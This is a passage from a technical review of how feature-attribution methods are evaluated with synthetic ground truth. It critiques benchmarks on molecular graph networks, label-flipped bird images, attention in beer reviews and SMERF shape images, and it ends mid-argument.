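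They also balanced the data. For a rule about fragments A and B, they used 1,200 molecules with both fragments, 1,200 with only A, 1,200 with only B and 1,200 with neither, and held out about 10% of each group. A network that looked only for fluoride would therefore get 75% of the molecules right under the rule "fluoride and carbonyl". But the balancing covered only the fragments in the rule. If a certain ring system often accompanies carbonyls in ZINC12, a network can still use the ring as a clue.

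McCloskey and colleagues trained two types of graph neural network on each rule, a graph convolution network (GC) and a message passing neural network (MPNN). They computed attributions with Integrated Gradients, using a blank molecule with all features set to zero as the baseline. A baseline should get a neutral prediction, so they filled two thirds of each training batch with blank molecules, half labelled positive and half negative. This brought the blank molecule's predicted binding probability to 0.5.

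They adapted the attribution AUC to these rules. If a rule has both required and forbidden fragments, they calculate one AUC for each kind and average the two. If a rule offers alternatives, or a molecule has two copies of a fragment, they try every combination as the ground truth and keep the highest AUC. Highlighting only one of several sufficient fragments therefore doesn't lower an explainer's score, whereas it could in the toxicity data of Walter and colleagues.

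The table shows half of the rules. The "edited" columns give the model's AUC on a set of altered molecules, described in the section on controls.

| Rule | GC model AUC | GC edited | GC attribution AUC | MPNN model AUC | MPNN edited | MPNN attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phenyl | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| naphthalene | 1.0 | 0.998 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.998 | 1.0 |
| no primary amine | 1.0 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.944 | 1.0 |
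| fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.995 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 0.61 |
| primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.915 | 0.60 |
| fluoride and unbranched alkane and (primary amine or no alcohol) | 0.999 | 0.947 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.869 | 0.66 |
| (phenyl and no carbonyl) or (alkyne and no ether) | 1.0 | 0.981 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.995 | 0.67 |
| unbranched alkane and no ether and primary amine and carbonyl | 0.996 | 0.975 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.812 | 0.62 |

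Over all 16 rules, the average attribution AUC of the GC networks falls from 0.98 for rules with one fragment to 0.84 for rules with two or three and 0.72 for rules with four. Their model AUC is at least 0.992 throughout.

### Editing the misattributed atoms

McCloskey and colleagues tested whether the attribution technique or the networks caused the low scores by examining correctly classified molecules with low attribution AUCs. Across several such molecules, they noted which atoms received credit but were not part of the rule. They then made small changes to those atoms, checked that the molecule still satisfied the rule, and ran the network again.

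One molecule satisfied the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl", and the network gave it a binding probability of 0.97. Integrated Gradients attributed part of this prediction to ring atoms outside the rule. McCloskey and colleagues altered these atoms and inserted an extra carbon between them and the amine. All three required fragments were still present, but the probability fell to 0.20.

Another molecule satisfied the rule that requires a fluoride, an unbranched alkane, and either a primary amine or no alcohol. The network again gave it a probability of 0.97, but Integrated Gradients highlighted the carbon of a carbonyl group, which has no role in the rule. McCloskey and colleagues then changed the carbonyl's double bond to a single bond. They report that the molecule still satisfied the rule, but the probability fell to 0.018.

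A network that had learned the rule would classify both versions of each molecule as binding. Since the predictions changed while the correct label did not, the networks must have responded to something other than whether the rule was satisfied. This argument holds even if the explainer was wrong, because the attributions only suggested where to edit. The same edits would have been evidence if someone had found them by chance.

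The preprint mentions one exception. Removing an atom can produce a chemically impossible molecule, and a network may react to its invalid structure instead of to the missing atom. McCloskey and colleagues therefore rely on a human analyst to keep the edits plausible.

They also tried the method on a hypothesis about a real protein, ADRB2. The proposed rule required a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain ending in a positively charged nitrogen. They used it to relabel molecules from a standard screening dataset, which gave 934 positives and 14,290 negatives. A GC network reached a model AUC of 1.0 but an attribution AUC of only 0.11, and the explanations consistently highlighted only the charged nitrogen group. This time the edit broke the rule, but the predicted probability fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

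### What a successful edit leaves open

A successful edit shows that classifier error exists but not how large it is. One network might depend mainly on stray ring atoms, while another might react to them in only one molecule out of a thousand. Either would yield a successful edit if the chemist chose the right molecule. In the earlier notation, the edit shows that $d(M,G)$ is above zero, but we would need the actual value of $d(M,G)$ to calculate how much of a low score comes from the explainer.

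The edit also does not prove the explainer right. In the amine example, McCloskey and colleagues changed several atoms and moved the amine further from the rings, so the drop in probability does not show which change mattered. The network may have depended more on the amine's distance from the rings than on the highlighted atoms.

In the carbonyl example, turning the double bond into a single bond normally also creates an alcohol by the preprint's definition, because it leaves an oxygen with a hydrogen attached. The rule requires a molecule with an alcohol to also have a primary amine. If the edited molecule satisfied the rule, it probably had an amine, and the network may have reacted to the new alcohol without taking the amine into account. That would still be a classifier error, but it would not confirm that the network had relied on the carbonyl in the original molecule.

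The ADRB2 result also leaves something unexplained. The rule covers nine atoms: six in the ring, two in the chain and the nitrogen. Suppose the network used only the nitrogen, and a faithful explainer gave it a positive score and every other atom zero. For a molecule that satisfies the rule, the nitrogen would outrank all atoms outside the rule and the other eight would tie with them, so the attribution AUC would be

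$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 8 \times 0.5}{9} \approx 0.56$$

The reported average of 0.11 is far lower, so the ring and chain atoms must usually have ranked below atoms that had nothing to do with the rule. The network may have treated the ring and chain atoms as evidence against binding, or Integrated Gradients may have given them scores that don't reflect how the network used them.

McCloskey and colleagues write that they assume Integrated Gradients is faithful, and also that the success of their edits confirms this. The edits offer some support, because attributions unrelated to the network would be a poor guide to its weaknesses. To measure this support, one would have to compare how often edits to the highlighted atoms succeed with how often similar edits to other atoms do.

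### Did the edits have a control?

The search was small and informal. McCloskey and colleagues inspected a few edits of a few misattributed molecules by hand, and found at least one successful edit for every rule without a high attribution AUC. They report no such search for the rules with high attribution AUCs. If the networks for those rules were just as easy to fool, a successful edit would be weak evidence about why the other explanations scored badly.

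The test that McCloskey and colleagues added in 2019 partly fills this gap, because they applied it to every rule. They added or removed an atom or bond in the held-out molecules in nearly every way that valence allows, then repeated the process. The resulting set, Zinc+2, is about 5,000 times larger than the original set, and each molecule in it is at most two changes away from an original one.

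Even a network with excellent attributions can make mistakes on this set. The GC network for naphthalene has an attribution AUC of 1.0, but its model AUC on the edited molecules is 0.998, so it must misclassify at least one of them at any threshold. Finding an edited molecule that the network misclassifies therefore does not distinguish it from the networks with poor attributions.

The networks' failure rates are more informative. If classifier error caused the low attribution AUCs, networks with lower attribution AUCs should generally do worse on Zinc+2. Over the 16 rules, the correlation between the two figures is about 0.47 for each architecture, just short of significance at the 5% level. For the GC networks, it drops to about 0.24 without the rule about fluoride, unbranched alkane, primary amine and alcohol.

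Some rules fit the explanation well. For the last rule in the table, the MPNN does much worse than the GC network on edited molecules (0.812 against 0.975), and its attribution AUC is also lower. Other rules do not fit it. The MPNN for "fluoride and carbonyl" has an attribution AUC of only 0.61 but scores 0.999 on the edited molecules. The MPNN for "no primary amine" has perfect attributions but scores only 0.944.

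The evidence that the network is at fault is therefore weaker for "fluoride and carbonyl" than for the amine rule. But the Zinc+2 results do not show that Integrated Gradients was wrong there. Stray atoms can shift a network's score without lowering its model AUC, and two small changes to a molecule may leave a misleading ring or chain intact.

McCloskey and colleagues conclude that misattributions make even rare failures easy to find. This claim is about the efficiency of guided search, but they report no success rate for either guided or random edits.

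Another approach is to run several explainers on the same networks. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, reused four of the rule datasets. They tried 195 configurations of each architecture and kept the best 10%, all with a predictive performance above 95%. CAM and Integrated Gradients generally scored highest. Since the networks were the same, differences between the scores must come from the explainers. But the comparison does not show which explainer best identifies what the networks use, because an explainer can score well by highlighting a fragment that the network ignores.

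Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues noticed that attribution scores fell late in training, even without overfitting, and that the timing of the drop was unrelated to how well the networks generalised. The networks evidently changed in some way that affected their explanations but did not show up in held-out performance.

### How accurate models miss required fragments

In *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, Sundar and Colwell (2020) studied simpler models and their training data to find out why accurate models get poor attributions. A fingerprint is a list of bits, here 2,048, that record which small fragments a molecule contains. Sundar and Colwell built four datasets, each with 600 active and 600 inactive molecules. A molecule was active if it contained three randomly chosen fragments, such as an alkyne, a benzene ring and a hydroxyl group.

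Sundar and Colwell trained naive Bayes, logistic regression and random forest models. Because some of these have no gradients, they used an explainer called sufficient input subsets, which looks for a set of bits that is enough by itself to keep the prediction close to its original value. They then traced the bits back to atoms. When several fragments shared a bit, they counted all the fragments as important, which can add irrelevant atoms to an explanation even if the explainer picked the right bits.

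Many of the models had very high AUCs but much lower attribution scores. Logistic regression more often missed atoms that belonged to the rule, and random forests more often included atoms that did not. Sundar and Colwell used the misattributed atoms to construct molecules that the models misclassified, as McCloskey and colleagues had done.

For the rule with alkyne, benzene and hydroxyl, benzene was not among the 20 features most correlated with activity. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 70% of ordinary molecules contain benzene, 5% an alkyne and 40% a hydroxyl, all independently. Only about 0.6% of inactive molecules, or about four out of 600, would then contain an alkyne and a hydroxyl but no benzene. A model that ignores benzene but otherwise follows the rule would misclassify only those four, so its accuracy on a set of 600 actives and 600 inactives would be about 99.7%.

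As a remedy, Sundar and Colwell added inactive molecules with some but not all of the required fragments. A model that ignores a fragment will misclassify the inactive molecules that lack only that one, so training penalises it. Their new set of inactives had 150 ordinary molecules, 150 with the first two fragments of the rule and 150 with the last two. They report that the models missed fewer required atoms and the attribution scores improved, but many irrelevant atoms remained and the models were still easy to fool.

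Sundar and Colwell's description of their new inactive molecules leaves out those with only the first and third fragments, which would penalise a model for ignoring the second. The description lists benzene second in one place and first in another, so it is unclear whether the new inactives forced the models to use it. McCloskey and colleagues had included every combination of fragments and still got low attribution AUCs for most rules with several fragments. Partly matching inactives can make a model use every required fragment, but they don't stop it from using others as well.

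Sundar and Colwell traced many of the irrelevant atoms to correlations already present in ZINC12. Ethers often connect alkynes to benzene rings or alcohols, so they were correlated with activity even though they weren't part of the rule. Sundar and Colwell identified such correlations by comparing their dataset with a random sample of four million ZINC12 molecules. After they corrected for this background, the strongest remaining correlations were between pairs of the three fragments in the rule (alkyne and hydroxyl, hydroxyl and benzene, and alkyne and benzene).

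This correction recovers the rule from the data without using a trained model, so it cannot show whether a particular model relies on ethers. To test that, someone would have to remove the ether and keep the three required fragments.

Sundar and Colwell also argue that if two accurate models get different attributions for the same molecule, at least one attribution must be wrong. That holds if the attributions are meant to explain why the molecule binds, but each may still be faithful to its own model, because two models can reach the same label through different fragments.

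### Later molecular benchmarks

Hadfield, Scantlebury and Deane (2023), in *Exploring the ability of machine learning-based virtual screening models*, moved the test into three dimensions. They surrounded each drug molecule with random points that stand for parts of a protein. In the simpler of their two rules, the molecule binds if one of its atoms lies within 4 ångströms of a matching point. They also trained a model on the drug molecules alone. Without the points, this model cannot learn the rule, so if it does better than chance, the drug molecules themselves contain information about the label.

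When Hadfield and colleagues introduced biases of this kind, all their models still predicted binding accurately but became much worse at identifying the atoms responsible. Because they changed the data on purpose, the decline is good evidence that the models had switched to other features, which a single low score on one dataset could not have shown.

For the 2025 benchmark B-XAIC, Proszewska and colleagues made the opposite edit, replacing the ground-truth atoms with carbon and leaving the rest of the molecule alone. The benchmark has 50,000 molecules and seven tasks, such as detecting boron atoms, indole (a pair of fused rings) or PAINS, a list of patterns that cause false alarms in drug screening. After the edit, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell from over 99% to below 1% for boron, phosphorus and halogens, from 99% to about 9% for indole, and from 94% to 40%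 for PAINS.

The networks therefore needed the intended atoms in the first four tasks, but they may have used other atoms as well. McCloskey and colleagues had tested for this by keeping the rule satisfied and changing the rest of the molecule. For PAINS, an F1 score of 40% means the network still flagged at least about 25% of the positive molecules (its recall) after the substitution, so it must have been using something besides the replaced atoms.

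Proszewska and colleagues also tested the network on artificial molecules made of randomly combined atoms, in which the atoms that usually accompany a pattern no longer reliably indicate its presence. Accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% for boron, phosphorus, halogens and indole. They did not run this test for PAINS or the two ring tasks. These results are stronger evidence than ordinary held-out accuracy that the network uses the pattern itself, though atoms outside the pattern could still shift the score.

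On this basis, they attribute differences in explanation quality to the explainers, but they acknowledge they cannot fully guarantee that the network relies only on the intended atoms. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) follows their recommendation and reports explanation scores only for the best-performing network.

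The doubt matters most for molecules without the pattern. The attribution AUC is undefined for these because they have no ground-truth atoms to rank, so Proszewska and colleagues expect all atoms to get similar scores and count any outlier as a failure. Integrated Gradients passed this test in only 39% of cases on average, although its average attribution AUC on molecules with the pattern was 0.85. They say such failures occur because the network's output remains unevenly sensitive to atoms even when none is relevant. If so, an explainer that reflects this unevenness is describing the network correctly, and at least some of the failures come from the classifier.

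## Can a dataset be built so that high accuracy requires the intended features?

Editing a molecule can reveal that a network doesn't follow the intended rule, but only after training and only where someone thinks to edit. Zhou and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by altering a dataset so that no classifier could reach high accuracy without using the features they had planted.

Zhou and colleagues make a dataset's original features unreliable before they add a new one, because otherwise a classifier could reach high accuracy without using the new feature. In their example of X-ray images with a timestamp, a classifier could do well by reading the timestamp or by recognising tumours as a doctor would. An explanation should highlight the timestamp only in the first case, and accuracy doesn't show which case applies.

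### Flipping labels

In a two-class dataset, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A classifier that sees only the original image cannot know whether a label was flipped, even if it recognises the original class every time. If it always answers with the original class, it is right with probability $r$. If it always gives the opposite answer, it is right with probability $1-r$. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most

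$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

When $r = 0.5$, the original image does not help predict the label, and when $r = 0.9$, a classifier that uses only the original image can reach at most 90% accuracy. For more than two classes, the designers choose a probability $R_{ij}$ of changing label $i$ to label $j$, and the maximum accuracy from the original image alone is the largest of these probabilities.

They then change part of each image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every image now labelled positive. A classifier that uses the watermark can be right every time, and any classifier whose expected accuracy is above $p^*$ must rely on it. Memorising the training labels doesn't help on held-out images, because each flip is random.

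The ceiling also limits how rarely a classifier can use the watermark. Let $q$ be the share of images on which the content of the watermarked region can change the prediction. On the remaining images the prediction depends only on the original features, so the accuracy there is at most $p^*$. The overall accuracy $p$ is then at most $q + (1-q)p^*$, which gives

$$q \ge \frac{p - p^*}{1 - p^*}$$

At 95% accuracy, $q$ must be at least 0.9 if $r = 0.5$, but it can be as low as 0.5 if $r = 0.9$. In the second case, a classifier could rely on the bird, the tumour or whatever else the images show for half of its predictions.

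On a finite test set, a classifier might also beat the ceiling by luck. If it ignores the inserted feature, the probability that it gets a fraction $p$ or more of $N$ test images right is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

Zhou and colleagues used 100 test images per class, so $N = 200$ and 95% accuracy means 190 correct answers. With a ceiling of 0.5, the probability of getting 190 or more correct without the inserted feature is about $1.5 \times 10^{-44}$. With a ceiling of 0.9, a classifier at the ceiling would average 180 correct answers, and the probability rises to about 0.008. But if someone trained 20 such classifiers, each with its own random labels, and none used the inserted feature, the chance that at least one would reach 95% is about 15%.

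### Why the absence of a mark counts

Zhou and colleagues define a manipulation's effective region as the pixels it changes. The evidence for a prediction may lie outside the effective region of the manipulation applied to that image. Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom edge. A classifier could use only the top edge and predict "negative" whenever there is no watermark there. For a negative image, a faithful explanation would highlight the empty top edge, but a benchmark that accepted only the bottom edge would count this as an error.

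The ground truth must therefore be the union of the regions that any manipulation could have changed, which Zhou and colleagues call the joint effective region. If only positive images get a watermark, the region on a negative image is where the watermark would have been.

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images with a handwritten digit in a randomly chosen half and a meaningless square pattern in the other. The digit determines the class. In ordinarily trained networks, the gradient highlighted both halves. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also reflects where the digit appears in other images. They consider it an error and prove that it occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the task.

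But a network has to check both halves to find the digit, so the joint effective region would include both. An explanation that highlighted only the meaningless pattern would then get the same attribution share as one that highlighted only the digit. Scoring against the joint region avoids marking correct explanations as wrong, but it misses errors inside the region. The watermark that Zhou and colleagues use raises the same issue, because the text appears at a random place in a rectangle and the whole rectangle counts as ground truth.

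Their guarantee is similarly limited, because high accuracy shows that a classifier uses something inside the region but not that it uses every part. The watermark reads "IMG" followed by four random digits, and a classifier that detects only the letter G can be as accurate as one that detects the whole text. The attribution share suits this guarantee because it does not require the explanation to cover the whole region. A recall score would penalise an explainer for leaving out letters that the classifier ignores.

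Zhang and colleagues count this dataset among those whose designers assume that a trained network uses all of the designed features and no others. Zhou and colleagues expect an attribution share near 1, which depends on the network relying almost entirely on designed features but not on it using all of them.

### Two earlier designs

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields, in every combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Replacing the scene with grey left the object network's accuracy at 93%, while removing the object reduced it to 10%, the chance level. The scene network showed the opposite pattern. An explainer should therefore give the object more attribution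 in the object network than in the scene network.

In a second series, Yang and Kim put a dog into every image of one or more scene classes. The dog identifies the class if only bamboo forests have one, and is useless if every scene does. With dogs only in bamboo forests, the network classified 97% of the bamboo images correctly, but only 78% after Yang and Kim removed the dog. Once seven or more of the ten classes had dogs, removing the dog changed the accuracy by at most two percentage points. Among the pixel-based explainers, Grad-CAM followed this decline in importance most closely. The output of guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed and still traced the dog's edges.

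In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed all birds on sky backgrounds and all dogs on bamboo forests. A network trained on these pictures told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in images without animals. They took this as evidence that the network had learned the spurious association, and their ideal explanation put all the attribution on the background.

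Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was highly accurate with the background alone, the animal alone, or both. The 97% figure therefore shows that the network can classify images from the background alone, but not that it ignores the animal. Adebayo and colleagues' own results also give reason to doubt that it does, since a network of the same design reached 94% accuracy on ordinary pictures of birds and dogs.

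They scored 15 explainers by how similar each one's map was to the ideal map, where 1 means identical. Thirteen scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. They also used a second ground truth, which weights the ideal map by the explainer's own attribution for the background without the animal. Every explainer scored at least 0.78 against this second ground truth, and VarGrad rose from 0.075 to 0.98. These higher scores are weaker evidence of correctness, because each explainer was scored against a map based partly on its own attributions.

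Zhou and colleagues raise the same basic objection to Yang and Kim: a scene classifier can always rely on the scene alone, so an explainer that gives a dog little attribution is not necessarily wrong. The objection is weaker here, because Yang and Kim claim only that the dog matters more in one network than in another, and they tested their networks by removing the dog from test images. Zhou and colleagues reply that these images were unusual. The training set had no bamboo forests without a dog, so the network's mistakes may come from the unfamiliar combination rather than a failure to learn the scenery. The drop from 97% to 78% shows that the dog affected the network's predictions, but it is a poor measure of how much the network relied on the dog in ordinary images.

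They also object to dividing an image along the outline of an object. If a dog-shaped hole remains in the background, a network could classify the image by the shape of the hole. In their own design, the boundary of the joint effective region does not depend on the label, so a network cannot use it to predict the label.

### Explaining networks that had to use the planted feature

For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species. The species formed four pairs that a network easily confuses, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. They chose manipulations that could occur by accident during data collection: a blurred periphery, a dimmed centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of noise, and a watermark.

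They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on a random pair and a random manipulation. They set $r = 0.5$ and applied the manipulation only to images with a positive new label. They evaluated only the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% test accuracy. The explainers were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based variant of SHAP.

None of the methods consistently put nearly all the attribution inside the region. SHAP did best, putting 69% of its attribution there on average when the region covered 40% of the image. That is about 3.3 times as much attribution per pixel as in the rest of the image ($0.69/0.40$ against $0.31/0.60$), but almost a third of the total was still on parts of the photograph that could not help predict the label.

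Results varied with the manipulation, and the explainers often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks detect watermarks and otherwise predict the negative class by default. This resembles the bias-term pitfall in graph networks, where nothing in the input is positive evidence for one of the classes. The plain gradient may be close to zero inside the region because a small change to a pixel does not create a watermark. A low share on negative images can therefore correctly reflect local sensitivity, although it would mislead a reader who wants to know what the prediction is based on.

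They also tracked the attribution share during training. With $r = 0.5$, a network with 60% accuracy could be using the region on as few as 20% of images, while one with 95% accuracy must use it on at least 90%. The share rose steadily with accuracy only for SHAP on watermarks. For the other combinations, the increase was slight or irregular.

In another 100 runs, Zhou and colleagues varied how visible the manipulation was, for example by printing the watermark in letters between 7 and 15 pixels high. SHAP gave larger watermarks more attribution, and no other combination showed a consistent trend. They find this worrying because people need explainers most for artifacts that they would not notice themselves.

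### Does a faithful explanation need a share near 1?

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a network with less than perfect accuracy may respond to features outside the region. They argue in a footnote that it is still reasonable to require a share near 1, because this distraction is small and accounts for at most 5% of errors. But the 5% limit applies to predicted labels, while the explainers describe scores, and noise can change a score substantially without changing the label. In the earlier example, noise received 47% of the gradient attribution even though the model was perfectly accurate.

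A simple model gives a rough estimate of how low a faithful share could be in this design. Suppose the watermark sets the score to $+1$ when present and $-1$ when absent, and the rest of the image adds $z$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. With a threshold of 0, the accuracy is $\Phi(1/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so 95% accuracy corresponds to $s \approx 0.61$. An exact explainer that gave one score to the watermark region and one to the rest would report contributions of size 1 and $|z|$. The region's share would be $1/(1+|z|)$, which averages about 0.71 at 95% accuracy and about 0.77 at 99%.

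SHAP's 69% is thus close to what an exact explainer could give for a network that barely passes the 95% criterion. SHAP may still have been inexact, because training discourages reliance on noise, many of the networks may have been well above 95%, and pixel scores that cancel in the sum still count towards the share, which could raise or lower it. But accuracy above 95% does not by itself require a share near 1, so a share of 69% is not proof of a 31-point explanation error.

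The differences between explainers are better evidence, because all five were applied to the same networks. If two explainers assign very different shares to the same region of the same image, the network's response to noise cannot account for the whole difference. Some of it may still come from how each method defines a contribution.

### A lower bound when the original features still help

With $r$ above 0.5, the bird in the photograph also helps to predict the label, and it is less clear how much attribution the planted feature should get. Zhou and colleagues derive a minimum from the Shapley value. They treat the inserted features $I$ and the original features $O$ as two players and expected accuracy as the proceeds. Let $a(F)$ be the accuracy when only the features in $F$ are available. Averaged over both orders of arrival, the values are

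$$v(I) = \tfrac12\bigl[a(I) - a(\varnothing) + a(I \cup O) - a(O)\bigr]$$

$$v(O) = \tfrac12\bigl[a(O) - a(\varnothing) + a(I \cup O) - a(I)\bigr]$$

Without any features, the accuracy is 0.5. The inserted features determine the label, so Zhou and colleagues set both $a(I)$ and $a(I \cup O)$ to the network's accuracy $p$. The original features alone give at most $r$. Substituting these values yields

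$$v(I) = \tfrac12\bigl[2p - 0.5 - a(O)\bigr] \ge \tfrac12\,(2p - 0.5 - r)$$

The two values add up to $p - 0.5$. Dividing by this sum gives the inserted features' share of the total:

$$\frac{v(I)}{v(I)+v(O)} \ge \frac{2p - r - 0.5}{2p - 1}$$

For a perfect network ($p = 1$), the right-hand side is $1.5 - r$, so the inserted features should get all of the attribution when $r = 0.5$, at least 60% when $r = 0.9$, and at least half when $r = 1$.

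Zhou and colleagues trained 120 networks with $r$ between 0.5 and 1, half on similar species and half on clearly different ones. All exceeded 95% accuracy. For watermarks, SHAP's attribution share fell as $r$ rose, as expected. The gradient's share also followed the predicted range, but only on images that had the watermark. The other manipulations showed no such trend, even for SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

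These failures are harder to interpret than those at $r = 0.5$. When $r = 1$, no labels are flipped, and a network that distinguishes a tern from a crow by the bird alone can be perfectly accurate. A faithful explanation would then attribute nothing to the watermark, but the formula still attributes half to it. This is because Zhou and colleagues define $a(F)$ by comparing the network's prediction for one image with the label of another image that has the same features $F$. They chose this over blacking out the missing features, which would produce unfamiliar images. All images with the same watermark status have the same label, so $a(I) = p$ whether or not the network looks at the watermark. The bound therefore reflects correlations in the data, like the version of SHAP that uses those correlations to fill in unknown features. Zhou and colleagues call the result somewhat counter-intuitive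 and leave open whether the definition is reasonable.

### Attention and rationales in text

Text classifiers often contain an attention layer, which gives each word a weight and passes on a weighted average of the word representations. Some researchers read these weights as attributions. Zhou and colleagues tested this interpretation on 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, so that only the articles predicted the label.

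The network's accuracy was over 97%, but the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received just 8.6% of the attention. In two further datasets, the articles matched the label in only one half of each review. Those in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. Zhou and colleagues trained 11 networks on each dataset, all with over 97% accuracy. The table gives the average attention, with the share of words in brackets.

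| Articles that match the label | Attention on these articles | Attention on the random articles |
|---|---|---|
| whole review | 10.3% (7.9%) | none in the dataset |
| first half | 15.9% (4.1%) | 5.9% (3.8%) |
| second half | 12.0% (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) |

When the second half contained the informative articles, the networks gave slightly more attention to the random ones. The results also varied widely between training runs. For the first-half dataset, the standard deviation was 25.7 percentage points, so the average of 15.9% describes few of the networks well.

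Unreliable labels cannot explain these results, since a network that ignored the articles would be right only half the time. The likely reason is that a recurrent network processes the review in both directions before the attention layer, so each word's representation includes its context. The representation of "beer" can therefore record whether the article before it was "a" or "the", and the network can use the articles while attending to other words. The attention weights may correctly show which representations the last layer uses and still be wrong as scores for the words themselves.

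Rationale models, in which a selector picks some of the words and a classifier sees only those, fared better. Zhou and colleagues tested one type trained by reinforcement learning and another with a continuous approximation of the selection. They set the selector to pick between 7% and 15% of the words. Precision and recall for the articles were close to the best possible in all but one case, where a model trained with the continuous approximation mostly picked the first few words of each review.

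When the text also contained random articles, the models still selected almost only articles, but they sometimes picked random ones and missed informative ones, especially the models trained by reinforcement learning. The classifier can ignore a useless word, so high accuracy does not require the selector to leave it out. A selector could also signal the label through its choice of words, which would make the rationale misleading. Zhou and colleagues mention this possibility but did not observe it in their experiments.

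### Backgrounds that carry no information

A designer who generates images from scratch can make the background uninformative without flipping any labels. The benchmark in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places geometric shapes on *Where's Waldo?* pictures. It draws the backgrounds for all six classes from the same distribution and uses different pictures for training and testing. If the classes are equally common, a network given only the background has an expected accuracy of 1/6. The networks reached about 99%, so by the formula for $q$, the shape must be able to change the prediction on about 99% of the images.

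This shows that the networks use the shapes, but not that they use the whole of each shape. The benchmark scores an explanation by its cosine similarity with the shape's mask, which is highest when the map covers the whole shape evenly. If a network recognises squares by their corners, a faithful map of it would therefore score lower. The absence problem may also arise, because some shapes are filled and others are empty. To recognise an empty circle, a network has to detect the background inside it. If the mask includes only the outline, attribution to the inside counts as an error, even though the inside contains evidence the network needs.

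The study used these scores mainly to find out which evaluation metrics can be trusted on real images, where no mask of the true evidence exists. It ran ten explainers on four networks and calculated how well each metric correlated with the cosine similarity. Average Drop, a common metric that keeps only the highlighted parts of an image and measures how much confidence the network loses, had the lowest correlation. It also gives a perfect score to a map that highlights everything, since such a map leaves the image unchanged.

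ARCC, a new metric that combines three measurements, had the highest correlation. The first measurement compares the loss of confidence after blurring the most and the least highlighted pixels, the second checks whether the explainer produces a similar map for the masked image, and the third gives compact maps a higher score. Any classifier error in the networks affects this ranking, because a metric can do well by giving high scores to maps that resemble the shapes, even where the network uses only part of them. A second comparison used FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with removable body parts. It is less affected by this problem because its score partly depends on how the network responds when a body part is removed. In that comparison, ARCC was no better than ROAD, which is the confidence measurement alone.

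The study then used ARCC to evaluate RefineCAM, its method for sharpening heat maps by multiplying maps from several layers. On real photographs, a version of RefineCAM scored highest among the Grad-CAM-like methods on each of the four networks, although DeepLift, which does not work from the maps of a chosen layer, scored higher still on one of them. On the Swin-Tiny network, sharpening raised the score of one Grad-CAM-like method but lowered the scores of the other four.

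## Can the features a trained model uses be measured directly?

Zhou and colleagues could force a classifier to use a planted region by flipping labels, but they could not tell which features inside the region it used or how it combined them. Interventions on the trained model can help answer this. Researchers add or remove one feature, leave the rest of the input unchanged, and record any change in the output.

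### Testing every combination of features

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, criticise evaluations that take high test accuracy as proof that a model relies on the expected features. In their benchmark, SMERF, they check the model before scoring any explanation. Each image has a black background of 64 by 64 pixels and up to three white objects in random places: a letter, a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4). The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, giving 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 groups of images.

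Seven convolutional networks were each trained on images labelled by a different rule. The boxes stand for spurious features, which a network may rely on fully (FR), not at all (NR) or under some condition (CR).

| Name | Rule |
|---|---|
| Simple-FR | positive if the large box is present |
| Simple-NR | positive if the letter is B, negative if it is A |
| Complex-FR | positive if both boxes are present |
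| Complex-CR1 | with the small box, positive if the large box is present; without it, the letter decides |
| Complex-CR2 | with the large box, positive if the small box is present; without it, the letter decides |
| Complex-CR3 | with the small box, the letter decides; without it, positive if the large box is present |
| Complex-CR4 | with the large box, the letter decides; without it, positive if the small box is present |

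Kim and colleagues left out groups whose images have no letter when the rule needs one, because the label is then undefined. This left 72 groups across the seven rules. They then tested each network on new images from each of its groups. Accuracy was 100% in every group for the two simple rules, and at least 95% in all but three groups for the complex rules. The lowest accuracy was 90%, for images with a B and both boxes under Complex-CR3.

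Ordinary test data can be a much weaker check. Suppose the rule requires both boxes, and 98% of the test images have both or neither, 1% have only the large box and 1% have only the small one. A network that looks only at the large box would be wrong only on the images where that box appears alone, so its accuracy would be 99%. In SMERF, the same network would get every image wrong in three of the twelve groups.

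Accuracy in each group also limits how much the network can depend on each object. Take two groups that differ only in whether the large box is present, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the network's accuracies on them. Removing the box turns an image from one group into an image from the other. If the two groups have different labels, the prediction must change whenever the network is right both times. If they have the same label, the prediction can change only when the network is wrong at least once. Hence

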